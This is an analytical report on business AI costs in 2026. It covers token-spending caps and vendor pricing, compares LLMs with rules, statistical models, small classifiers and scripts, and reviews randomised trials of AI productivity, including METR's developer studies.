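In spring 2026, some technology companies treated heavy token use as the mark of a good employee, a practice called "tokenmaxxing". Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, which sells the chips that produce tokens, said something was wrong if an engineer earning $500,000 wasn't using $250,000 worth of them. Amazon and Meta ran leaderboards of token use, and Meta counted AI use in performance reviews. These practices rewarded employees for adding to their company's costs.

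In April, Landymore (2026) gathered the best-known cases of very high AI spending in *Bosses Are Blowing More Money on AI Agents*. The New York Times had found individual users with bills above $150,000 a month. An Nvidia research head had told Axios that computing for the team cost far more than its employees. The Information had reported that engineers at Uber had already used up the company's AI budget for 2026.

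Amazon and Meta closed their leaderboards in May. Amazon had found that employees were using tokens just to climb the ranking, according to 张's *从"Token竞赛"到"Token节流"*, a June report from the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. Uber then introduced a monthly spending cap of $1,500. Landymore (2026), in *CEOs Now Being Forced to Reverse Course, Cut AI Spending*, describes the cap as per employee, but 张 specifies that it applies to each tool, so someone with two tools could spend $3,000. The cap is fairly loose, since $1,500 at November's Opus prices buys about 340 of the cached 100-step tasks, or 17 every working day.

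Landymore also relays a report that one company spent $500 million on Claude in a month. The company is unnamed, so nobody can check the figure, and it is a poor guide to what an ordinary firm should expect to spend.

Meanwhile, vendors were replacing flat fees with usage-based billing. A flat fee per user works for conventional software because a heavy user costs the vendor little more than a light one. With agents, a vendor charging a flat fee could lose a great deal on its heaviest users. Usage-based billing passes that cost to the customer, which then has a reason to check how its employees use the agents. Some vendors combine the two. Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, an agent for office work, requires a licence starting at $30 a month and charges for use on top.

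Citi, the American bank, moved from a flat subscription to usage-based billing in June, and on June 24 it switched off Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. An internal email obtained by 404 Media called these models "the primary driver of elevated enterprise consumption". *Major Companies Throttle Employee AI Access as Costs Exceed Budgets* (Nolan, 2026) summarises 404 Media's report. Citi kept cheaper models and recommended one for simple questions and another for designing software.

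Most businesses on Ramp spend little on AI. The $7,500 per employee per month that news stories that summer often cited for "AI-pilled" firms is a Ramp figure for only the top 1 percent of its businesses. In July, the median firm in that group spent $7,400, while the top 10 percent spent roughly $650, according to PYMNTS's *Corporate America’s Top 1% Spend $7,400 Per Employee on AI* (2026). The typical company spent less than $13. By October, Kharazian's figures were $10,200 for the top 1 percent, $801 for the top 10 percent and $16.32 for the median firm.

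From September to December, more companies set limits, but total AI spending didn't fall. SnipVote's *Ramp data shows AI spending stalling just as Anthropic nears its IPO* (2026), an AI-written summary of a TechCrunch article, reports that spending grew 1.5 percent across August and September. Spending then reached a new peak in October. Engineering teams still accounted for 72 percent of the spending that Ramp could assign to a department, while customer support's share had grown from 0.8 percent in June to 13.3 percent.

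*AI Spending Cuts Hit Apple and Big Tech Engineers* (Blake, 2026) reports that Apple cut some engineers' daily AI allowance from $300 to $200 in October. The lower allowance still comes to $4,000 over 20 working days. A leaked Accenture memo appeared to limit staff to $29 of Claude a month, but *AI is getting the travel-policy treatment* (Waterschoot, 2026) explains that the $29 came from central funds and that projects could pay for more. Accenture denied that it had set a firm limit. In late November, *Salesforce Memo Sets AI Token Budgets of $100 to $1,000* (Business of GTM, 2026) described monthly budgets that varied by role.

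Ramp also looked for signs of agents working around the clock and found none. Sunday's share of weekly token use fell from 9.8 percent in the last quarter of 2025 to 6.3 percent in the third quarter of 2026, about the same as for card purchases. *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data* (Stevens, 2026) concludes that employees still start and supervise most AI use. However, the weekly pattern doesn't show how long each task runs, and an agent that an employee starts on a weekday can still cost a lot by the end of that day.

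Despite these limits, AI may be worth its price to some businesses. Anthropic's Economic Index report of September 2025 found that business customers who used Claude through their own software used it more for costlier tasks than for cheaper ones. After adjusting for other differences between tasks, a 1 percent higher cost was associated with only about 0.29 percent less use. This suggests that a task's value mattered more to these firms than its cost.

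The data come from Anthropic and leave out firms that found Claude too expensive to try. They also predate the leaderboards, which showed that people can use a lot of AI without getting much from it. Firms may have become more sensitive to price since then. At the 2025 rate, a 21 percent price cut would raise use by about 7 percent, far less than the 29 percent that Ramp's October figures imply. But use was already growing, and switching to cheaper models lowers the average price even if no model's price changes, so the gap is only weak evidence that firms have become more sensitive to price.

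### What each remedy gives up

A cap makes the bill predictable, but it stops good uses along with bad ones. The task from the previous section costs $40 by hand and $14 with AI, of which $4 is for computing and $10 is for review. An employee who reaches the cap and does the next such task by hand saves the firm $4 in computing but raises the total cost by $26. Budgets by role or project are better, because the person who sets them may know what the work is worth. Databricks, a data company, sets no cap for its engineers, although it sells software that lets other firms set one.

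Switching to a cheaper model sacrifices some quality, and the extra review can cost more than the switch saves on tokens. That risk hardly matters for sorting emails, and Haiku costs one-fortieth as much as Opus for short requests.

Caching doesn't affect quality, so a firm should usually try it first, but long pauses reduce the savings. If the 100-step agent waits ten minutes near the end for a manager's approval, the five-minute cache expires and reloading the conversation costs $1.09 instead of 4 cents. Anthropic will keep text cached for an hour at a higher storage price. Anthropic also halves token prices for work that can wait, such as processing documents overnight, but an agent that needs an answer before its next step can't use that discount.

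Firms can also keep conversations short. In the earlier example, splitting the 100-step task into two 50-step sessions cuts input tokens by 42 percent, to 6.9 million. But the second session starts without what the agent learned in the first, so someone has to decide what to carry over.

Model routing software estimates how hard each request is, then sends easy ones to a cheap model and hard ones to an expensive one. Blake reports that AT&T cut the cost of advanced tasks by "up to 56%" this way, which is the best case, not the average.

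The router's mistakes can easily use up the savings. Suppose it sends a $4.43 Opus task to Sonnet for $2.21, and the firm reruns any failure on Opus. Counting only tokens, this saves money as long as Sonnet fails less than half the time. But if reviewing each attempt takes $10 of a person's time, routing costs more once Sonnet fails on more than about 15 percent of tasks, even assuming that Opus never fails.

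Switching models during a long conversation can also cost more than it saves, because one model can't use another's cache. Moving a 200,000-token conversation from Opus to Sonnet means caching it all again, which costs 50 cents. Sonnet then saves about 3 cents a step, so the agent needs around 16 more steps to recover that cost.

### Whether vendors sell below cost

If vendors are selling tokens at a loss to win customers, a business case based on today's prices could fail when they stop. Landymore asserted in June that they were. Outsiders had little information to check this at the time, but Anthropic published its accounts in October 2026, before a planned sale of shares.

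In early 2025, Anthropic earned about 40 cents for every dollar it spent on computing and infrastructure, so customers were not covering the full cost, according to *Anthropic's IPO* (Lorica, 2026). By the June quarter of 2026, it earned $2.08 per dollar and made an operating profit of $974 million after counting the cost of training new models. Its net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026 came largely from non-cash accounting adjustments to the value of its convertible financing, so the loss does not prove that customers were being subsidized.

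So Anthropic no longer sells below cost on average, though some products may still lose money, especially flat subscriptions with heavy users. Anthropic's accounts don't show whether OpenAI covers its costs. OpenAI's average price on Ramp fell by 38 percent between August 1 and early September, to 48 cents per million tokens, while Anthropic's fell by 22 percent, to 90 cents. OpenAI may be more efficient, or it may be accepting losses or smaller profits to gain customers.

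Prices could still go up. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts the company's commitments to buy computing at roughly $800 billion and notes that its growth slowed in the third quarter. If revenue falls short of those commitments, Anthropic will want to charge more. But competition has been pushing prices down, and a customer who can easily change vendors has some protection against increases.

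A buyer doesn't need to predict whether computing prices will rise or fall, only to calculate how large a rise would erase the savings. For the $40 task, computing could rise from $4 to $30, seven and a half times today's cost, before using AI cost as much as doing the work by hand. An agent that used $20 of computing and $10 of review for the same result would lose its cost advantage if computing prices rose by only 50 percent.

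## When rules, statistics or ordinary software do the job as well

A firm can avoid most of an LLM's running cost by using fixed rules, statistical models or scripts instead. These cost very little per task, but someone has to build them first, and each does only one job. Older research mostly favoured these simple methods, but only some of its findings still hold at the end of 2026, so a firm has to look at the particular type of task.

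### Rules and forms

Fixed rules, such as "approve any taxi fare under $40 that has a receipt", work when people can state the condition exactly and the input arrives in a known format. A form supplies that format. If an employee picks "taxi" from a list, the software doesn't need an LLM to work out what kind of expense it is.

Google's best-known advice on the subject, Zinkevich's *Rules of Machine Learning*, predates commercial LLMs. Rule 1 is that engineers should not be afraid to launch a product without machine learning. An essay on Predictive Analytics World quotes Zinkevich's reasoning that machine learning needs data, and that where it would bring a 100 percent improvement, a heuristic, or rule of thumb, "will get you 50% of the way there". The 50 percent figure is itself a rough estimate.

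Rules become harder to maintain as they multiply, though. Rule 3 in *More about Rules of Machine Learning* (2018) is to choose machine learning over a complex heuristic. Twenty yes-or-no conditions allow more than a million combinations, too many to check by hand. A firm that keeps adding exceptions to its expense rules will eventually have a system that its programmers are afraid to change.

### Predictions from tables of data

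Predicting which customers will leave, or which borrowers will default, usually starts from a table with one row per past case. Linear regression gives each column a weight and adds up the results:

$$\hat{y} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 x_1 + \dots + \beta_k x_k$$

Here $\hat{y}$ is the prediction and the $x$ values are the columns, such as late payments and years as a customer. Software picks the weights $\beta$ that best fit the past cases. A manager can read from the weights how much one more late payment changes the prediction. A decision tree sorts cases through a series of yes-or-no questions. Gradient boosting builds hundreds of small trees one after another, each correcting some of the earlier trees' errors.

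Grinsztajn, Oyallon and Varoquaux (2022) found in *Why do tree-based models still outperform deep learning on tabular data?* that tree-based models beat neural networks on medium-sized tables, even ignoring the networks' slower training. Foundation models for tables have since weakened that conclusion. A developer trains such a model once, typically on millions of artificial tables. The user then gives it past and new cases together, and it returns predictions without further training. These models are not LLMs and are far smaller.

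*OmniTabBench* (Jiang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) compared three families of models on 1,815 datasets, using default settings. Boosted trees did best on 31.6 percent, neural networks on 33.9 percent and TabPFN v2, a foundation model, on 34.5 percent. Trees tended to win when the numbers in a table were heavily skewed, as incomes and invoice amounts often are. Neural networks tended to win on larger tables with many categories, and TabPFN on small ones, with about 2,800 rows on average. These percentages don't show how much accuracy a firm would lose by always using trees. The ranking also varied widely when fewer than 50 datasets were used, so a vendor's comparison on five datasets is weak evidence of which model is best.

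*Beyond IID* (Purucker, Tschalzev et al., 2026) ran a harder test, comparing foundation models with tuned trees and neural networks on 142 tabular datasets. Foundation models were significantly better on half of the datasets, equalled the best rival on another 20 percent, and clearly lost on the other 42. Most of the losses were on datasets with more than 100,000 rows or with groups that the model had not seen before, such as a new hospital or country. Several of the researchers work at Prior Labs, which makes TabPFN, so they had no commercial reason to exaggerate these weaknesses.

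By September the gap had narrowed again. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) compares the best version of its new model with the strongest conventional model on each of seven benchmarks, and reports that it won 89 percent of comparisons on average. Tuned neural networks still came out ahead on large tables, on new groups and on predictions about later periods. The company ran these tests itself, but the results point in the same direction as the earlier ones. A firm can no longer assume that boosted trees are the most accurate choice.

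Trees may still be the better choice. The free licence for TabPFN-3.5 forbids commercial use, including using its predictions in a company's internal decisions, so a firm has to pay for a commercial licence. Purucker and colleagues also found that foundation models cost less to set up, because they need no tuning, but more per prediction. That favours trees for a bank that scores millions of payments a day.

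Speed depends on the hardware. *TabDPT-Turbo* (Hosseinzadeh, Labach and colleagues, 2026) reports that its foundation model takes 0.76 seconds per 1,000 rows for fitting and prediction together. That is faster than the published times for every boosted-tree program, but the model ran on a high-end graphics processor, and the boosted-tree times came from different hardware.

### Forecasts

The simplest useful forecast for seasonal sales is that next December will look like last December. Statisticians call this the seasonal naive method. Exponential smoothing averages past values and gives recent ones more weight:

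$$\hat{y}_{t+1} = \alpha y_t + (1-\alpha)\hat{y}_t$$

The new forecast $\hat{y}_{t+1}$ combines the latest actual value $y_t$ with the previous forecast $\hat{y}_t$, and $\alpha$ sets how quickly older data lose influence. ARIMA, a more flexible method, predicts from past values and past forecast errors, usually after removing any trend. Free software can choose ARIMA's settings automatically.

Zeng and colleagues found that a tuned linear model with a single layer matched many of the leading forecasting models built on transformers, the type of neural network behind LLMs, according to the survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026). *FACTS-MAS* (2026) likewise says that simple linear models could match or beat several transformer models. These results date from 2022 and 2023, before today's foundation models for forecasting.

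*Foundation or Formula?* (Ebrahim, Ali and El-Kotory, 2026) tested TimesFM-3, which Google released in August 2026, against classical methods at forecasting 12 steps ahead. The test used 7,200 artificial series generated from nine known processes, so the model could not have seen the data. TimesFM-3 had the lowest error in 16 of the 36 combinations of process and series length, and a classical method had the lowest in the other 20. The table compares each method's error with that of the best method in the same combination.

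| Method | Median error (best = 1) | Worst error (best = 1) | Time per series |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seasonal naive | 1.20 | 5.65 | 3 ms |
| Exponential smoothing, automatic | 1.19 | 3.50 | 107 ms |
| ARIMA, automatic | 1.03 | 2.22 | 2,370 ms |
| TimesFM-3 | 1.01 | 1.31 | 47 ms |

TimesFM-3 was rarely far from the best method, while every classical method did badly in at least one case. Even without a graphics card, it was also about 50 times faster than automatic ARIMA, although it used 12 processor threads and ARIMA used only one core. So the statistical method doesn't always need less computing time. But either is fast enough for a firm that forecasts 500 products once a month, since ARIMA would finish in about 20 minutes on one core.

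The classical methods' failures were partly predictable. ARIMA did worst on seasonal series with only two years of monthly data, because the automatic procedure left out seasonality. With four or more years of data, ARIMA's error on one strongly seasonal process was 21 to 24 percent lower than TimesFM-3's, and even the seasonal naive method beat TimesFM-3 there. Ebrahim and colleagues found no significant difference between TimesFM-3 and ARIMA on 101 real American economic series, all from after the model's documented training data.

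In artificial series for products that sell only occasionally, such as spare parts, about 70 percent of the values were zero, and TimesFM-3's standard forecast was also close to zero. A forecast of no sales has a low average error, but a shop that followed it would keep running out of stock. When the researchers measured what matters for stock, simple averages of past sales did as well as any other method.

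Other comparisons give mixed results. *FETS Benchmark* (2026), which covers 17,010 experiments on energy data, found that foundation models beat tuned boosted trees on most measures and ran on comparable hardware, so a firm with thousands of electricity meters should consider them. But a foundation model can also miss a pattern that a small model detects. *Foundations without Fundamentals* (Ghoroghchian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested forecasts of the Delaware River's flow at one point using readings from 100 miles away, with a lag of about 14 hours between the two places. Adding those readings cut the error of a linear model with 840 parameters, trained for a few minutes on an ordinary processor, by 24 percent. It cut the error of Chronos-2, a foundation model from Amazon, by 6 percent. The two models ended with similar errors because Chronos-2 had been more accurate without the extra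 readings.

A builder's merchant that sees planning approvals months before the orders arrive has such a signal, and should at least try a small linear model. It should not paste its sales figures into a chatbot and ask for a forecast of the next quarter, because the survey reports that LLMs used this way can be less accurate than statistical methods and that small changes to the input can disrupt their forecasts. The merchant also cannot use TimesFM-3 under Google's free licence, which excludes commercial use.

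### Sorting text

Firms have a lot of text to sort, such as complaints by subject, invoices by type and reviews by tone. A small language model such as BERT can do this after training on labelled examples. It reads the text and returns a probability for each category. An LLM needs only a list of the categories and perhaps a few examples in the prompt.

Valdes Gonzalez (2026), in *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification*, compared three small classifiers with GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on four public datasets, using January 2026 prices. The scores below are F1 scores out of 100, which combine the share of a category's items that the model finds with the share of its choices that are right. The Claude figures are for prompts without examples. The last column, calculated for this report, applies the November price of Claude Haiku 5.5 to the same number of tokens.

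| Texts (categories) | Labelled examples for training | Best small classifier: score, cost per million texts | Claude Sonnet 4.5: score, cost per million texts | Cost per million at Haiku 5.5 prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (2) | 25,000 | 94.8, $33 | 96.5, $1,175 | $39 |
| Short phrases from reviews (2) | 47,144 | 94.4, $8 | 91.8, $327 | $11 |
| News stories (4) | 120,000 | 94.6, $10 | 91.4, $440 | $15 |
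| Encyclopedia entries (14) | 560,000 | 99.4, $7–11 | 98.8, $750 | $25 |

Valdes Gonzalez concludes that small classifiers are the better choice for this kind of work. At January's prices, Claude cost at least 35 times as much to run as the small classifier on every dataset, but Haiku 5.5 would now cost less than four times as much. Valdes Gonzalez didn't test Haiku, so it may not match the scores in the table. It may also split the same text into more or fewer tokens, which would change its cost. Even so, cost per text is now a weak reason to avoid an LLM for short texts.

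At these prices, the cost of errors matters more than the cost of tokens. On film reviews, Claude made about 16,000 fewer mistakes per million texts than the best small classifier and cost $1,142 more, so it was the better buy if a mistake costs more than about 7 cents. On news stories, the small classifier was cheaper and more accurate, and Claude's only advantage was that it was easier to start using.

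However, an easier start is a big advantage. The small classifiers learned from between 25,000 and 560,000 labelled examples, and the comparison leaves out the cost of labelling them. The comparison also bases their running costs on a server that is always busy. Keeping that server on all year costs about $1,670, whether it sorts a million texts or a hundred. A cloud service can shut it down between requests, but the first text after a pause has to wait for it to restart.

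### Scripts and agents

Robotic process automation (RPA) is software that clicks through screens in a fixed order to move data between systems that have no direct connection. A programmer specifies each step, whereas an AI agent chooses its next action based on what is on the screen.

Kapoor and colleagues warned in *AI Agents That Matter* (2024) that researchers often built elaborate agents without comparing them with simple baselines. On a standard coding test, simple methods such as calling the model again after a failure did about as well as the elaborate agents for much less money. Those simple methods still used an LLM, but in *Performance, Scalability and Maintenance*, Schulz, Buchaim and colleagues (2026) compared an agent with a script that did not.

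Both programs had to fetch breast-scan reports from a Brazilian laboratory's website for a doctor who had been downloading them by hand. Each processed 69 patients, then repeated the work a week later. The agent ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash-lite, a small and now dated model.

| | Script | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Reports missed, of 142 | 0 | 5 |
| Wrong or duplicate downloads | 5 | 11 |
| Time per patient | 16 seconds | 207 seconds |
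| Cost per report | $0.030 | $0.187 |

The script did better than the agent on every measure, but it saved only about $22 in computing costs over the whole experiment. The agent's 11 extra errors matter more, because they cost more than the extra computing if each takes more than about $2 of someone's time to fix. Schulz and colleagues also report that both programs downloaded every expected report for every registered patient, which is hard to reconcile with the agent's five missing reports.

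A stronger model would probably make fewer mistakes at a higher price. The more serious limitation is that the website's layout didn't change during the test. Scripts break when a button moves, and the main argument for agents is that they can cope with such changes. The result applies to a stable website and doesn't show which program would be cheaper to run on fifty websites that change every few months.

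### What simplicity saves besides money

The script and the agent in the breast-scan project also failed in different ways. The script's wrong downloads came from a single fault in how it read the page. It sometimes read the wrong part, or a part that was still loading. The developers found the fault in the logs and corrected it, and it didn't recur in later tests. The agent missed five reports in the first week and none in the second, although the patients and instructions were the same. Schulz and colleagues could not explain the change.

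Conventional software is predictable, so a programmer can save a set of test cases and rerun them after every change. If a customer disputes a decision, the firm can point to the rule that produced it. With regression, the firm can similarly point to the model's weights. Ebrahim and colleagues make the same point about ARIMA, and add that when TimesFM-3 forecasts badly "there is nothing to inspect".

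A small classifier is harder to explain than a rule, but the firm controls it. Valdes Gonzalez notes that the firm can keep an exact copy of each version, reproduce an old decision and restore an earlier version if an update causes trouble. A vendor may change or withdraw a rented LLM. The firm can also use the small classifier's probabilities to accept confident answers and send doubtful ones to a person. Response times were steadier too. On news stories, the slowest 1 percent of answers took about half a second or more from the small classifiers and more than 4.5 seconds from Claude.

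In *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), Sculley and colleagues, then at Google, argued that the model is a small part of a working machine learning system. Most of the effort goes into collecting and checking data, serving predictions and monitoring for problems. Changing one input can alter how a model uses all the others, so a seemingly harmless edit to a customer database may make churn predictions less accurate months later. Such dependencies are harder to trace than those in ordinary code, which programmers can usually find by reading it.

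The argument applies to boosted trees and small classifiers as much as to newer models. A firm that trains its own classifier has to retrain it when customers start complaining about new things. If the firm rents an LLM instead, the vendor handles the training and hosting, and the firm can add a category by editing a sentence in the prompt. The firm still has to monitor the answers and test them again whenever the vendor changes the model. For a company with no data scientists, renting an LLM may well be less work than maintaining a classifier.

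### The volume at which a special-purpose tool pays

The best argument for a general model is that it needs little set-up. *Utilizing LLMs for Industrial Process Automation* (2025) describes this advantage in editing programs that control industrial robots. A conventional tool could have made the same edits, but the researchers would have had to specify every corner case and how the cases interact. The LLM handled the variations without such a list, including in code that had built up over many years. In forecasting, Ebrahim and colleagues similarly found TimesFM-3 most useful for a firm with many different series and nobody to examine each one.

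Whether the saving in set-up outweighs the higher running cost depends on volume. Suppose a firm wants to sort documents. An LLM costs $2,000 to set up and $0.01 per document. A small classifier costs $30,000 to set up, mostly for labelling and engineering, and $0.0001 per document. With $F$ for set-up cost and $c$ for cost per document, the two cost the same at

$$N^* = \frac{F_{\text{classifier}} - F_{\text{LLM}}}{c_{\text{LLM}} - c_{\text{classifier}}} = \frac{\$28{,}000}{\$0.0099} \approx 2.8 \text{ million documents}$$

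A firm that processes 10 million documents a year recovers the extra set-up cost in less than four months. One that processes 50,000 a year would need 57 years, so it should use the LLM.

Claude Opus 5.5 costs about a cent to read a 1,500-word document and give a brief answer. A cheaper model is often good enough for short texts, but the break-even volume rises steeply as the price falls, reaching 31 million documents at a tenth of a cent each.

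Maintenance also raises the break-even point. Suppose the classifier costs $5,000 a year more to maintain than the LLM. At a million documents a year, it saves $9,900 in running costs but only $4,900 after maintenance, so the firm breaks even after 5.7 years instead of 2.8. Below about 505,000 documents a year, the classifier never breaks even.

A difference in accuracy can change which option is cheaper. If the classifier misfiles two more documents in every hundred than the LLM, and each mistake costs 50 cents, the extra mistakes cost a cent per document. That is more than the classifier saves per document, so it is more expensive at any volume. If the LLM makes the extra mistakes instead, the break-even volume halves to 1.4 million documents. A firm should therefore test both on a few hundred of its own documents before it spends $30,000. Running the LLM for this test costs almost nothing.

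The claim that an agent needs little set-up can also be marketing. The agent that fetched the breast-scan reports needed custom tools for filtering, downloading and spotting duplicates, plus a carefully written prompt to stop it from repeating searches. Its developers used ordinary code for the critical steps because the LLM was slow and unreliable at them. A firm should estimate the cost of any such engineering before treating an agent as the cheap way to start.

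### Software that AI writes once

Besides having an LLM do the task every time or having programmers write software by hand, a firm can have an LLM write the software, then check it and run it for almost nothing. The LLM's cost then depends on how often the software has to change, not on how often people use it.

Schulz and colleagues describe two earlier projects that used LLMs to work out how to extract data from websites. Posedaru and colleagues (2024) had ChatGPT find the relevant parts of a page and write a function to extract the data. The function then ran locally without using any more tokens. The results were satisfactory, but the test covered only three websites. The second project, AutoScraper, generates precise addresses for the data on a page. It generally did better than other ways of prompting an LLM in tests on larger collections of sites.

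In the breast-scan project, the script saved about 16 cents per report compared with the agent. Suppose a coding agent writes a similar script for $7, roughly what Artificial Analysis measured per coding task for GPT-6 Astra, and a programmer spends four hours testing it at $100 an hour. The script then costs $407 and pays for itself after about 2,600 reports, assuming the browsing agent is already set up. If each redesign of the website requires another $7 and an hour of testing, a repair pays for itself only if the site then stays unchanged for about 680 reports.

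The doctor in the study needed 71 reports, too few for the computing savings to cover the cost of even a script written by AI. A hospital group that fetches 1,000 reports a day would recover that cost in three days. Most of the cost is the programmer's time. Skipping the test is risky because a faulty script repeats the same mistake on every report until someone notices.

AI can also make small models cheaper to build. An LLM could label 20,000 of the documents in the earlier example for $200, with people checking a sample, and a coding agent could do much of the engineering. For tables, *Pocket Foundation Models* (2026) similarly transfers a foundation model's knowledge to boosted trees that run on an ordinary processor. A small model trained this way may copy the larger one's mistakes, so people should check the sample rather than the same LLM doing so.

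Cheaper AI lowers the price of processing each document with an LLM, which raises the break-even volume, but it also lowers the cost of building a replacement, which reduces that volume. The table repeats the document example with both changes.

| Cost to set up the classifier | LLM price per document | Break-even volume |
|---|---|---|
| $30,000 | $0.01 | 2.8 million |
| $10,000 | $0.01 | 0.8 million |
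| $30,000 | $0.001 | 31 million |
| $10,000 | $0.001 | 8.9 million |

In this example, a tenfold fall in the LLM's price matters more than a two-thirds fall in the cost of building the classifier. The reverse could easily be true for long agent tasks, because each run costs dollars and a script can sometimes replace the whole run.

### Which tasks suit which method

A firm that doesn't yet know its volume can start with an LLM and save the corrected answers. If volume grows, the firm can use those answers to train a classifier or test a script. Starting with the expensive special-purpose tool makes sense only when the firm already has enough volume and expects the task to stay the same.

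| Task | Method to try first | When to consider something else |
|---|---|---|
| Applying exact conditions to structured input | Rules or a form | Exceptions multiply until nobody can test the rules |
| Predicting an outcome from a table | Boosted trees, or regression if the firm must explain each decision | The table is small or nobody can tune a model, which favours a foundation model for tables |
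| Forecasting a few series with four or more years of history | Seasonal naive and ARIMA | The firm has many varied series or short histories, which favours a foundation model for forecasting |
| Sorting millions of texts into fixed categories | A small trained classifier | Categories change often, labels are scarce, or an LLM makes fewer costly mistakes |
| Moving data between a few stable screens | A script, perhaps written by AI | The screens differ widely or change often, which favours an agent |
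| Varied, low-volume work with free text | An LLM | The same request keeps returning, so that ordinary software can handle it |

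## How much AI speeds up work in controlled studies

Many firms buy AI to speed up their employees rather than replace them, so the business case depends on how much faster the employees become. Comparing people who use AI with people who don't can be misleading, because those who choose to use it may already have been faster. In a randomised trial, chance decides which workers or tasks get AI, so a large difference in the results is probably due to the AI.

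Some studies measure time per task and others count finished tasks, and the two percentages are not interchangeable. If a task takes a share $t$ less time, output per hour rises by

$$\frac{1}{1-t}-1$$

A worker who needs half the time for each task can do twice as much in the same hours. Likewise, an 18 percent time saving allows 22 percent more output, and taking 19 percent longer on each task reduces output by 16 percent.

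### Trials of early assistants

The best-known early figure comes from a single coding exercise. For *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023) hired 95 freelance programmers in May and June 2022 to write a simple web server. They chose 45 at random to use GitHub Copilot, which at the time suggested code as a programmer typed. The 35 people who finished in each group took an average of 71 minutes with Copilot and 161 without it, a reduction of 55.8 percent. The estimate is rough because the sample was small, and its 95 percent confidence interval is 21 to 89 percent.

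The exercise suited Copilot because it was a standard problem with no large body of existing code to understand, and because the pay rewarded speed. Participants earned $160 for finishing within half an hour but $20 for finishing after two and a half hours. Peng and colleagues counted the work as finished once it passed 12 automatic tests, and did not examine its quality. Three of the four researchers worked for Microsoft or its subsidiary GitHub, which sells Copilot.

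In *Generative AI at Work* (2023), Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied customer-support staff doing their ordinary jobs at a software company. The company gave them an assistant, built on OpenAI's GPT-3, that suggested replies during chats. It introduced the assistant gradually, mostly in late 2020 and early 2021, so the researchers could compare staff who had it with those who did not yet have it. Across 5,179 workers, the assistant raised the number of problems resolved per hour by 14 percent. Novices and less skilled workers gained 34 percent, while the most experienced gained almost nothing. After two months on the job, workers with the assistant did as well as those with more than six months' experience without it. A support centre that is always training newcomers therefore has a better case for such a tool than one with veteran staff.

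Noy and Zhang (2023) gave 453 college-educated professionals short writing tasks typical of their occupations, such as press releases and brief reports, and let a random half use ChatGPT. Those with ChatGPT took 40 percent less time, and graders rated their work 18 percent higher. But the tasks were self-contained and didn't require knowing a particular customer or finding out what a manager meant, which takes up much of the time in real office work.

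The choice of task can even reverse the result, so a firm that tested only one kind of task could draw the wrong conclusion about another. Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2023) ran an experiment with 758 staff of Boston Consulting Group. On 18 tasks within GPT-4's abilities, consultants with the model completed 12 percent more tasks, worked 25 percent faster and produced better answers. The same experiment included the problem just beyond GPT-4's abilities that Lijo used to work out the cost of errors, on which consultants did worse with the model than without it.

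Gains were smaller when large companies tested Copilot-style assistants on their developers' normal work. In *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, Cui, Demirer and colleagues combined three randomised trials at Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed Fortune 100 company. Across 4,867 developers, access to the assistant raised completed tasks by 26 percent. If hours stayed the same, that is about 21 percent less time per task, well under half the reduction Peng and colleagues found. Even with thousands of developers, the 95 percent confidence interval for the increase in completed tasks runs from about 6 to 46 percent. Individual output varies so much from week to week that a firm testing a tool on 30 people could easily miss a gain of this size.

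### METR's trials with experienced developers

METR, a nonprofit research organisation that evaluates AI systems, studied people who had less to learn from an assistant. From February to June 2025, 16 experienced open-source developers worked on projects they already knew well. They listed 246 tasks, and METR randomly assigned whether they could use AI for each one. Most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. METR (2026) reports that tasks took 19 percent longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2 to 39 percent.

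The developers didn't notice the slowdown. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20 percent. According to Fortune, the result surprised the researchers too. One possible reason for the slowdown is that developers wrote more code when they could use AI. More code takes longer to check, and the measured time included checking. METR researcher Kwa (2026) estimates that they added between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per task with AI.

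METR began a second trial in August 2025, after agents such as Claude Code had become common. It included 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, and covered more than 800 tasks. Returning developers took 18 percent less time on tasks with AI, and new developers took 4 percent less. The confidence intervals run from 38 percent less time to 9 percent more for the returning group, and from 15 percent less to 9 percent more for the new group, so neither result rules out that AI made no difference.

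METR calls this second set of results unreliable, mainly because developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part because they would have had to do half their tasks without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made refusals more common. Of the developers METR surveyed, 30 to 50 percent said they had kept some tasks out of the trial because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

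Suppose, for example, that a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours by hand. AI saves one hour on each of eight tasks and nine hours on each of the other two, cutting the total from 100 hours to 74, a saving of 26 percent. If the developer submits only the first eight tasks to the trial, the measured saving is 10 percent.

METR concludes that its estimates are probably too low. This is somewhat uncertain, because developers withheld tasks on which they expected AI to help, and the first trial showed that such expectations can be very wrong. Still, developers' expectations seem to be somewhat informative. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), a pseudonymous reanalysis of the data, estimates a speedup of 6 percent overall and 12 percent on tasks that developers had predicted would go much faster with AI. Adjusting for the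 missing tasks and people, with assumptions chosen to favour a large effect, brings the estimate to about 20 percent.

Agents also make it harder to measure how long work takes. Some developers worked on something else while an agent ran and found it difficult to say how long either task had taken. A trial in which people finish one task at a time may miss much of the benefit of running several agents at once.

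In *Vibe Coding*, a review of research on AI-assisted programming, Michels, Abu Ghazaleh and colleagues (2026) conjecture that AI speeds up work on new code, but that the gains shrink or reverse on mature projects. This could explain both the 26 percent gain and the 19 percent slowdown. It fits the web-server exercise and METR's first trial. It fits METR's second trial less well, because the new recruits, some of whom came from smaller and younger projects, seemed to gain less than the returning developers. The intervals overlap so much that this is weak evidence either way, and no study that Michels and colleagues reviewed was designed to test the conjecture.

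### What people believe about their own speed

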